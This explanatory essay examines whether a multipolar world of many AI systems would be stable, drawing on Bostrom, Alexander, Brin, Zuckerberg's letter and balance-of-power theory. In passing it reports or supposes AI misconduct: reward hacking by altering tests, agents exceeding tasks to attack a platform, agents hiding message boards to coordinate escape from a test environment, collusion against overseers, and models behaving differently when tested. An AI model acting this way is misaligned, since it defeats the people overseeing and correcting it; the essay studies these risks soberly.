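# Would many AI systems keep one another in check? Balance of power and instability in a world of many AIs

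## What does it mean for AI systems to check one another?

In a balance of power, rivals restrain one another because any one that grows too strong meets the combined resistance of the others. Historians of diplomacy use the idea to explain how independent states survive beside stronger neighbours, and some writers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how foreign governments might react to such systems. One proposal for making this safer is to have many powerful systems under separate control, so that no system or owner goes unopposed.

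The proposal that many AI systems would keep one another in check is vague. "Many" could mean four systems or four billion, and either governments or the systems themselves could do the restraining.

### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the opposite arrangement its usual name, a singleton. This is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart would all qualify. On Bostrom's account, all of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all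 held back but no one dares to hold back alone.

Bostrom's term "singleton" can cover a population of separate agents that have all come to hold the same values, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. So a million AI systems that share one set of goals and act on them together are a singleton.

Bostrom discusses multipolar scenarios in chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's guide to that chapter, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world, and says it could arise by itself or because people arrange it for safety's sake. This definition includes a world in which one system is far more powerful than the others but has not yet taken over, and there the weaker systems could do little to restrain it. The argument about mutual restraint therefore needs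 a stricter definition of a multipolar AI world, as one in which several AI systems, or the parties that control them, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

Scholars of international relations call a world with one centre of power unipolar, with two bipolar, and with more than two multipolar. The entry on polarity at the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that some people use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar, and cites Bostrom's chapter for that looser usage. In much of the AI literature, a world with two matched AI powers therefore counts as multipolar, though a Cold War historian would call it bipolar.

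The more important difference is between a few evenly matched systems and a very large population. With three or four, each party can watch all the others, and if one pulls ahead, the rest know which one to join forces against. With millions, no party can watch all the others, so restraint has to come from markets, law, custom and each party's own security. A large population also changes over time. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence 17* that if every new AI draws its resources from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short, because the kinds that reproduce most come to predominate.

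A balance of power does not require spreading power as thinly as possible. Dean Ball (2026) makes this point in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog that gives his own views, not the company's. He uses a metaphor he finds in America's founding documents, a solar system in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, rather than a scatter of equal rocks. He wants no single actor, or small set of actors, to be able to dominate the rest. Some actors could still be a good deal larger than others, though he does not say how much larger.

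### Who does the checking

Four kinds of party might restrain one another: states, companies, individual users who each have their own AI, and the AI systems themselves. Writers easily shift between these levels, but there can be a balance at one level and none at another.

Suppose two states hold AI of equal strength, so that neither can conquer the other. Inside each state, one government may still control every data centre and autonomous weapon. Ball explains that this would matter more than it used to because governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres can produce the revenue, a state may no longer need its people's cooperation. Citizens could then be left without a check on their own government, even though the two states still check each other.

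Suppose the world has two equally strong frontier developers (companies or states that train AI at or near the highest current capability), and each runs ten thousand copies of a single model. There are then twenty thousand AI systems and a balance between two developers, but only two designs. Copies of a model have the same trained parameters, so any flaw in one copy is also in the other 9,999. If an input makes one of the models misbehave, half of all the systems fail at once. This is a correlated failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause.

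A different problem for individual users is whether they control the AI they use. Most people reach a powerful model through its developer, who runs it and can change it, refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, or "weights", the many numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model or train it further for purposes the developer never had in mind, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

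So open weights could give users an independence that a rented service does not. They also give it to criminals, which is one reason people who like the idea of many AIs disagree about how widely to share weights. Hardware limits this independence too, because a person who can download a model but cannot afford to run it gains little. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which were becoming smaller and more widely distributed, with present-day AI systems, which are becoming larger and run in ever larger data centres, while closed models face more restrictions.

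Where users do rent access to AI models, many of them can depend on very few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a developer's model. Thousands of firms that compete with one another might all lose the same service at once.

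Finally, the AI systems themselves might be the parties. This makes sense only if they can act in ways that their owners did not direct, as a misaligned AI might. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, though not necessarily out of malice. For example, a coding system rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to alter the tests, because that earns the same reward as writing working software. A much more capable system with unintended goals might resist correction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether anyone could control a superintelligence. One camp expects that whoever builds it first will control it and dominate everyone else, while another expects that nobody will control it.

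A balance among AI systems is possible without one among companies. A single company with no rivals could run five models of different designs, each able to inspect and halt the others. The reverse is also possible, and more worrying: companies might stay evenly matched while their AI systems cooperate with one another against all the companies. Separate systems can already work together in ways nobody planned. Ball cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He concludes that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries without their operators' authorisation.

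A peaceful balance among AI systems may require that every one of them be better off not seizing power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a single AI facing a single human authority, and writes the AI's net incentive to seize power as Δ. Its formal results cover only that case. For several AI systems, it conjectures that if even one has Δ ≥ 0, the only equilibrium (a situation in which no party gains by changing its own conduct alone) involves some conflict. The conjecture is unproven, and the paper acknowledges that schemes in which humans play AI systems off against each other are difficult to formalise.

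### Four ways of checking

Competition is the mildest way for AI systems to check one another, and it needs no intention to restrain anyone. In Bostrom's account of competition among states, a country with a ruinous economic system falls behind, some of its people leave, technology from elsewhere eventually reaches it, and the example of better-run societies encourages reform. The equivalent for AI would be a developer whose assistant invents facts and who loses customers to a rival with a more honest product. Such competition punishes only the faults that customers can see and care about.

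Deterrence works by threat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that states might attack a rival to prevent it from gaining a runaway lead in AI. A government that expects such an attack has a reason to slow down or share what it has. The paper reasonably treats the attack as a danger rather than a remedy, since deterrence keeps the peace only while nobody has to carry out the threat. Deterrence also requires that the threatened party has something to lose and that others can tell who did what. An AI system that can copy itself to other computers may meet neither condition.

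Policing means stopping the act itself. For example, an AI system guarding a network might notice another system copying itself onto machines without permission and cut it off. This can work even on a party that threats would not deter. A city's police answer to courts and a legislature, but a multipolar AI world has no higher authority, so the parties have to police jointly or let one of them do it for everyone. If that one becomes strong enough to overrule all the others, the result is a singleton.

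Auditing means inspecting and reporting. One company's model might check code written by another company's model for hidden flaws. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes devices attached to AI chips that could let one government verify that another's systems lack particular dangerous capabilities. A further version of the devices would block certain steps, such as a very large training run, until several states approved, which goes beyond auditing into policing. An audit restrains no one unless somebody acts on the finding, by taking their business elsewhere, making a threat or shutting the system down.

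### What "stable" can mean

In the study of states, "stability" has several meanings. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), the political scientists Deutsch and Singer asked whether a larger number of powers makes the world more stable. They defined stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, that no nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that large-scale war does not occur. For AI, it helps to separate three of the things people mean by the word.

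If stability means the absence of war, a singleton could provide it as well as a balance of power could, so a peaceful world may have no checks left in it. Peace might last longer under a singleton. Bostrom thinks one might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge.

Checking one another can also mean preventing a takeover, so that no party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all its rivals together. Evenly matched powers that fought endlessly would meet this standard, and unequal powers might too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes guarantees that AI will not shift the balance of power among major states from guarantees that it will not threaten any state's sovereignty, above all by undermining its nuclear deterrent. Under the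 second, weaker guarantee, a country could fall far behind and still be safe from conquest.

The remaining sense is that humans keep their influence. Ball argues that people can lose it while elections continue as usual. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* describes how this could happen economically, without a war or a takeover. Cheap machine substitutes push wages down to about the cost of the machine, perhaps below what a person needs to live, and people who own no capital depend on charity or redistribution. To detect such a change early, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes measuring stability by whether AI capabilities, data and computing power stay spread out and whether each societal actor can still check the others.

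In practice, a situation can fit one of these senses and not another, and writers do not always say which they mean. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, for example, lists three types of stable outcome for the transition to powerful AI: unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. "Stable" there means only that the situation would last, as human extinction would. Similar confusion has arisen in research on the stability of the international system. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020) surveyed that research, found that theorists who analysed the same problems often reached opposite conclusions, and attributed this to their starting assumptions and simplified models.

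### The premises of the optimistic argument

The hopeful claim is that a multipolar AI world would be stable in all three senses. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that asks readers to take decentralised futures more seriously, nonetheless lists proliferation, takeover attempts and coordination traps among their risks, and each of these is a way for some step in the argument to fail. There are six steps. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all six would hold together about 26 percent of the time. The figure is only an illustration, and the steps are not in fact independent (careless developers, for instance, also produce more dangerous systems for the others to contain). It does show why an argument whose every step seems likely can have an unlikely conclusion. The argument needs the following:

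1. Several systems, or the parties behind them, stay closely enough matched that none gains a decisive strategic advantage. A close race today is not enough, since the gap has to stay small while AI speeds up the development of AI.
2. The systems fail independently. If they share a flaw, the system that should catch an error makes the same error.
3. They, or their owners, are willing to check one another. The alternative is collusion: cooperation among AI systems at the expense of the people they are meant to serve or be checked for.
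4. Together they can stop the worst actor, meaning the most reckless, malicious or misaligned party that holds a capable system. Much depends here on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack compared with what the attack costs. If one attacker with a modest system can do damage that no number of defenders can prevent, good conduct by everyone else does not help.
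5. Rivalry does not wear down safety standards. In a race to the bottom, each party lowers its standards because the others might lower theirs, even if all of them would prefer to be careful.
6. Humans benefit from the result. AI systems could restrain one another perfectly well and leave people with no say in what the systems do, just as two great powers can keep the peace between themselves at the expense of the small country that lies between them.

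## Why might many AI systems be safer than one?

People who want many AI systems usually fear what would happen if there were only one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. In a June 2015 email published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

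They announced OpenAI that December and explained the idea to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and that ideally they would be extensions of individual people's will, much as people already treat email and phone apps as part of themselves. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower "Dr. Evil" by giving its work away. Altman replied that people can stop the occasional villain because most of them are good and act together, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He thought a single AI far more powerful than everything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

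Altman argues that other systems can make up for a faulty one, and that the well-meaning outnumber the malicious. Later writers have added that rival AIs would report one another's misconduct, and that a society with many AIs could learn from its mistakes. These four arguments have different premises, so one can fail while another holds.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within the month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that Dr. Evil is the wrong person to worry about, because that worry assumes that whoever has a superintelligence can control it. Alexander would be delighted to learn that anyone had usable control over the first one. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's hope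 is that the best researchers join her and give her a long lead. If she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is switched on.

This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", a jump in ability so sudden that there is no period in which everyone has an AI of similar strength. In Alexander's example, an AI about as clever as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. The second is that powerful systems are hard to control. When Google Maps tells someone to drive off a cliff, Google patches it, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the patch.

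Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes most sense if progress is slow and the systems stay manageable, because there would then be many roughly equal AIs and the remaining worry would be who owns them. Even then, he doubted that openness would achieve much. People once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and governments can break up monopolies. He argued that a company could escape these checks only if its AI became more powerful than the government before officials noticed. That would be a fast takeoff, in which publishing the research is dangerous even if the AI obeys its user, because a malicious person could use it.

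Alexander's slow case depends on a government that stays answerable to its citizens, but the government could itself be the monopolist. Events since 2015 also seem to fit his assumption of a slow takeoff better than his assumption that people can control AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in his August 2026 letter *The Future is for Everyone* that rivals now copy one another's AI innovations within months, which is closer to a slow takeoff than a fast one, at least so far. On control, according to *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Platformer's reply to the letter, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and recreated them after the company deleted the first ones.

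Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted the logic of the Dr. Amoral story in a message quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He wrote that if takeoff is hard and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous builder who has enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing was still right in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment.

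### No single error that nobody can correct

Everyone who designs a powerful system will get something wrong, perhaps including the goals they give it. If one system dominates, everyone has to live with its errors, and people who notice an error have no power to fix it. With several systems, the others keep working when one is faulty and can restrain it. This is safer only if the systems have different faults and the sound ones are strong enough to contain the rest.

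In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg argues that any single superintelligence, however well built, would have to favour some people over others because people's values conflict. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation with ultimate power would tempt ruthless people to fight their way to the top. One organisation would also probably put less effort into attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses than a whole field of competitors would, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to go unnoticed.

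Whether several AI systems are safer than one depends heavily on whether sound systems can contain flawed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, so that relying on one system carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. With five systems whose flaws are independent, if any majority of sound systems can contain the others, disaster requires at least three flawed systems, which has a probability of about 0.9 percent. If a single flawed system can do irreparable harm whatever the others do, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If all five systems share every flaw, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one system.

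The science writer Matt Ridley expects many species of AI to hold one another in check, as species do in nature. According to the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, an account of a talk he gave in London in 2026, he said that viruses and great white sharks never take over because their competitors limit them.

Humans are the obvious counterexample to the idea that species keep one another in check. Alexander had already observed that a small step in intelligence separates early humans, whom lions often ate, from modern humans, who have to pass laws to protect lions from extinction. Ecosystems can also fail to contain new species. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), David Brin, a science fiction writer who also favours competition among AIs, compared generative AI to an invasive species because it is spreading through an internet that has no defences against it. He concluded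 that people would have to build the checks deliberately.

### Defenders outnumber attackers

Altman's reply about Dr. Evil assumes more than that most people are good. It also requires that their AIs be about as capable as the villain's, that somebody notice the threat in time, and that defence not take vastly more resources than attack. Alexander's essay opens with a parable in which the last condition fails. In the 1920s, scientists who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb invent a version that anyone can build from Model T parts, and send the instructions to every household. If a single household builds it slightly wrong, it destroys a hemisphere, however careful the others are.

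Zuckerberg expects the defenders to win for a different reason. He writes in Meta's letter that police and armies already have more weapons and intelligence than criminals. With AI, he argues, they will also have more computing power to run the same models, and sometimes better models. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can secure critical systems before the public release.

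The two reasons support different policies. If safety comes from the number of decent people, it makes sense to give everyone the strongest AI available. If it comes from the state's greater resources, the state has to stay ahead of everyone else, and citizens have to trust it. Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favours individuals, but he also writes that defenders must always have greater power and resources. These aims are compatible only if the defenders answer to the individuals, which requires political institutions as well as software.

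Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, makes a more practical case for broad access, a position he calls "plural AI". In the interview *Plural AI* (2026), he argues that people who run websites need capable tools to secure them, and that the best way to provide those tools is to make them widely available. He thinks defenders of software have the advantage in the long run, but he expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adapt faster. He also says many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, so keeping weights secret would not stop those attacks.

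Even Alexander now finds more merit in this view than he did in 2015. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he writes that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could decide whether people are free yeomen or "corporate serfs". He also counts criminals' use of open weights as a drawback. The defenders' advantage has to be assessed separately for each kind of attack, since it may hold for software but not for engineered diseases.

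### Rivals expose one another

Humans may soon be too slow to notice what AI systems are doing, a problem that Brin's proposal addresses and the other arguments mostly ignore. He thinks only other AIs will be quick enough, so people should set them to watch one another. His model is the competition that societies have used to restrain powerful people in markets, science, democracy, sport and the courts. In court, for example, each side's lawyer has a strong incentive to find flaws in the other's case.

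In the WIRED scheme, each powerful AI would be a separate individual with a registered identity and roughly the same strength as its peers. To make the identity hard to fake, the AI would keep an identifying core, which Brin calls a "Soul Kernel", in one particular piece of hardware, though most of its work could run elsewhere. Customers and other AIs could check this core and refuse to deal with any system that lacked one. Weaker systems would need a registered AI to vouch for them. An AI that detected and reported a harmful act would earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. An AI that lost its host, perhaps after a legal case, would have to find another trusted one or become an outlaw.

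Nobody would have to define every kind of misconduct in advance, and the AIs doing the monitoring would improve as fast as the ones they monitor. But the scheme needs the AIs to be roughly equal, and one that wins extra processing power for good reporting becomes stronger than its rivals. Brin seems to have seen this problem. In a follow-up post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he suggested letting AIs that grow and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that the competition stays fair. He admitted that this part could be tricky.

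Rewarding accusations also encourages false ones, unless somebody can tell which are true. If humans cannot follow what the machines do, it is unclear who could judge. When a reader said that competitive games need rules and referees, Brin agreed, but in the original article he declined to say what the court would look like. He ends that article by saying he does not know whether the idea will work, only that nothing else can.

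Other versions require less. Naam would like the whole AI community to use each other's AIs to check each other's AIs, a form of auditing that developers could start now. Zuckerberg hopes that leading laboratories will build models with different values that can check one another. Neither idea requires an AI to have an identity or ambitions of its own, so neither creates the competitors for resources that Brin's scheme depends on. But a company that finds a fault in its own model this way doesn't have to disclose it.

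### Everyone's lawyer

Zuckerberg also uses lawyers as an example in Meta's letter. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, the advantage would disappear, and Zuckerberg expects that justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more money and a better lawyer. He reasons similarly about a superintelligent hacker and a superintelligent business, and concludes that a balance of power is the foundation of safety.

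The example works because there is a court that both sides have to attend, laws that neither side wrote for the occasion, a judge whom neither can replace, and someone to enforce the verdict. Giving both parties equally good lawyers improves this arrangement but could not create it. Without a court, neither lawyer has any reason to give way. The judge also has to be able to follow the arguments. If both lawyers are far cleverer than the judge, the verdict may go to the more persuasive one, who may not be right.

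The lawyers might not be equal either. Meta plans to offer free versions of its AI and to sell additional computing power by auction. If more computing power produces better legal arguments, the richer litigant will still have the better lawyer. The gap could well be narrower than today's, which would be a gain, but a smaller one than in the thought experiment.

The hacker example has no judge. Zuckerberg is optimistic there because he expects everyone's AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could use them, so the example depends on repairs keeping up with attacks. The business example needs property rights, contracts and some protection against monopoly. For AI systems in general, it is unclear what would do the job of a court, particularly between states or between AIs that are no longer under their owners' control.

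Meta stands to gain if people accept the conclusion. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that the company announced alongside the letter that it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would later publish a version of another. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor, pointed out that the policies in the letter match Meta's business: faster approval of data centres, export controls that hold back Chinese rivals, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for training one model on another's output. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the evidence closely. The evidence that wide distribution improves security comes mainly from cases where faults could be repaired afterwards: the record of open-source software, and companies such as Hugging Face using open models to patch weaknesses.

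### Learning from failures that are not final

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that "Safety is error correction." He says that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed this way, and objects that AI researchers can now reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and every airline changes its procedures. A world of many AIs would have more accidents to learn from, each of them smaller, and more people free to study them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes the related point that the public has often found faults in released models that the developers' own testers missed.

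Naam relies heavily on this argument in an essay of July 2026. He expects a world of many AIs to bring accidents, malicious uses and side effects, as the printing press, the internet and mobile phones did, though all of these improved lives on the whole. In the interview he classes AI with these technologies rather than with nuclear weapons, and recalls that Pope Alexander VI declared in 1501 that the Church must control the presses. Naam's family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, and he fears concentrated power more than accidents. He argues that the case for a singleton rests on thought experiments, while a century of history shows the danger of concentrated power, so those who want a singleton must supply very strong evidence.

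Naam said he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That premise matters most, because people can't learn from an accident that kills everyone. But his answer is in tension with his demand for evidence beyond hypotheticals. Human extinction can't have a track record, so any evidence would have to come indirectly from experiments, near misses, or measurements of what models can do. He could accept such evidence, but if he doesn't, no warning could persuade him in time.

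A Platformer columnist makes the same point, writing that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does propose limits on physical materials and faster development of cures to counter biological weapons. He also says that misuse has been possible for decades and has rarely become a serious problem. He thinks society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge, which is sensible if the first example does little damage.

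### Keeping control of the systems themselves

The columnist's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power over the systems and overlooks whether anyone can control them. An AI that nobody controls is dangerous whether one company owns it or a billion people each have a copy. Alexander made the same complaint in 2015, but the columnist can cite models that hacked real organisations during routine tests.

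Meta's letter does discuss the control of AI, so it is a little unfair to object that it ignores the problem. Zuckerberg argues, in part, that billions of people will not trust an AI agent with their lives unless it serves their goals. If billions do come to use and scrutinise such agents, then, developers will have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals. But people can only judge the behaviour they see. An agent that books travel and drafts contracts well for years may earn its owner's trust without anyone learning what it would do if it could seize resources unnoticed. Wide use is therefore decent evidence that agents are useful, but weak evidence of how they would behave in rare, high-stakes situations.

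He is more worried about AI that improves itself. He accepts that any laboratory that refuses to let its AI work on self-improvement will fall behind, and that such an AI might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outmatch everybody else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. Several laboratories might reach this stage together, and their systems could balance one another if some were benevolent, but he doubts that anyone can count on that. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to devote the large majority of it to people's own goals and still stay competitive in self-improvement. He also thinks laboratories should monitor the self-improving systems and coordinate if any behaves harmfully.

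His own figure makes this remedy look fragile. Suppose people's agents have 90 units of computing power and a self-improving AI has 10. If the AI becomes a hundred times more efficient, its 10 units do the work of 1,000, about eleven times what everyone else has. For people to stay ahead, the AI's share would have to be below 1 percent, or its improvements would have to reach everyone's agents quickly. Sharing the improvements would restore the nine-to-one ratio, but everyone's agents would then run on methods the self-improving AI had devised. Any flaw in those methods, or anything the AI had hidden in them, would be in every agent.

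## Do rival states keep one another in check, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Zuckerberg's phrase "balance of power" comes from the study of states, as does much of the confidence that such a balance would work. If rivalry lets small states survive beside large ones, it might also restrain AI systems, or the companies and governments that run them. That depends on whether rival states do check one another, and on whether AI resembles states in the ways that make those checks work.

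### Why states are expected to balance

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known version of the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that no authority stands above the states and that they want to survive. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, it could attack any of them, and the victim would have no higher authority to turn to. The others therefore build up their own forces, which Waltz called internal balancing, or form alliances, which he called external balancing. They also copy the leader's weapons and methods, because a state that doesn't will fall behind. Waltz expected a balance to form even if every state would rather dominate. He claimed only that a new balance would tend to form after an old one broke down, not that any particular balance would last.

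Political scientists disagree about how many powers make a balance of power most stable. Deutsch and Singer argued in 1964 that more powers bring more stability. Two powers form one pair and five form ten, so five powers have more possible partners, and their quarrels are less likely to line up along a single divide. Each power also has to spread its attention over more rivals, so it has less to put into an arms race with any one of them. Waltz argued the same year that a world with two great powers is more stable, because each knows exactly who threatens it and can't leave the job of resisting to somebody else. With several powers, he argued, each can misjudge who is dangerous or hope that another will do the resisting. Waltz accepted that two powers would overreact to each other, but he thought miscalculation among several was worse.

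Deutsch and Singer's theory favours spreading AI among many developers, while Waltz's favours two evenly matched ones. But Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention may not apply to AI. A government has a limited number of officials and can't study ten rivals as closely as one. An AI system with enough hardware could run more copies of itself to watch every rival at once.

### What happened outside modern Europe

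Scholars built balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and mostly tested it there. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines the theory outside modern Europe, using eight case studies that together span more than 2,000 years. The same project produced a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), which covers Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, the kingdoms of ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

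The theory did badly in these cases. The editors write that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". By hegemony they mean that one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others. For instance, the kingdom of Qin had conquered all its rivals in China by 221 BCE. Dominance was rarely total, and even Rome had neighbours it didn't control, so the editors count a system as mainly hierarchical when one state dominates most of it. Few of these dominant states would therefore qualify as a singleton, but their neighbours had still failed to restrain them.

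Kaufman and colleagues collect several explanations for this. Every threatened state gains if somebody stops a would-be conqueror, whether or not it helped, so distant states leave the work to those on the border. A border state that can't win alone may submit in the hope of mild treatment, and others join the conqueror for a share of the spoils. A clever conqueror encourages this by buying off its opponents one at a time. States may also be unsure which of several ambitious powers is the real danger, and an alliance against the old dominant power can clear the way for a new one. Copying the leading state's methods is also difficult, because reforms hurt powerful people at home, who resist them.

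AI developers would face many of the same temptations. A company far behind the leader might earn more by building products on the leader's model than by paying for a rival model. That choice would make business sense for each company, but if they all made it, the leader would be unopposed.

The historical test has limits as a guide to AI. Europe avoided domination by one power for centuries, partly because new powers such as Russia and the United States joined from the edges. None of the ancient states had nuclear weapons. According to Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a summary of a review of four books on the subject, the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might hold if it separates the ways in which states resist from Waltz's prediction that a balance results. For AI, the important question is whether a balance results,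 since failed resistance would be little comfort.

### Why a fast shift in power can cause a war

A balance can also break down violently while the parties are still fairly equal. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could avoid the destruction by dividing whatever they disagree about according to their chances of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, summarises his two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Delaney thinks that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

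Robert Powell generalised the commitment problem in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). Suppose a declining state and a rising state disagree about a stake worth 1. If they fight today, each has a 0.5 chance of winning it. Once the rising state has finished growing, the declining state's chance will be 0.2. If they go to war, the two sides together lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the stake, or 0.075 each.

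Fighting today is worth 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 0.8 − 0.075 = 0.725 by fighting and will never settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.275. If the declining state cares mainly about the long run, it does better by attacking now. In general, if its chance of winning falls from p to q and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, no deal can buy off a patient declining state when

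p − q > c₁ + c₂

Here the expected loss of power is 0.3, which is twice the total cost of war.

The rising state would like to prevent the attack by promising the other side 0.45 forever. Both would gain, and the rising state would keep 0.55 instead of the 0.425 it could expect from fighting now. But once it has grown stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise, and nobody can force it to.

The rising state could instead concede the whole stake until the shift is complete. With these numbers, that is enough only if the period before the shift ends makes up at least about 21 percent of what the declining state cares about. A shift that takes twenty years leaves much more time for concessions than one that takes two months. A sudden lead in AI could therefore be more dangerous than an equally large lead that builds up slowly.

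The formula also implies that the prospect of enough destruction could prevent such a war. If fighting would destroy 0.9 of the stake, as a nuclear war might, then even a fall from 0.5 to zero would not be worth fighting to prevent. States also consider preventive attacks more often than they launch them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

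### Five things that are true of states

Arguments based on the balance of power among states rely on facts that usually go unstated. Rivals can see roughly how strong the others are and have time to respond. They can't copy themselves, rarely merge, and usually expect to survive a defeat. None of these is certain to hold for AI.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) examine several of them in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which argues against a race between the United States and China. They warn that a country could lose such a race, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of the AI altogether. They mostly write about states that own AI rather than about AI systems as independent rivals, which would have some further peculiarities.

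States can use satellites to count a rival's missile silos and airfields. AI capabilities are harder to measure, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and the tests for them are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments might therefore each conclude that they would win a war. Either one might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

Miles Brundage offers a partial remedy in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Training the strongest models takes large data centres, and only a few firms make the necessary chips, so governments can estimate how much hardware a rival has. But they can't easily tell who is using a data centre or what for, and they can't see the rival's training methods, which might get far more out of the same chips. If the rivals are AI systems, tests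 may also mislead. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

**Having time to respond.** The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic bomb, and the two countries took decades to develop the hotlines, treaties and habits that made their rivalry safer. Brundage contrasts this with AI, where private companies' positions already change within weeks or months. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that they do serious harm before any human can intervene. The name comes from the 2010 "flash crash" in the American stock market. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision.

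Fearon is less worried about the pace. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he points out that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people still have to build the factories, reorganise the armed forces and settle thousands of practical questions, often while disagreeing about them. This slows the leader and gives everyone else time to respond. The argument is convincing for drones and ships but weaker for software, which a developer can install on many machines in a day.

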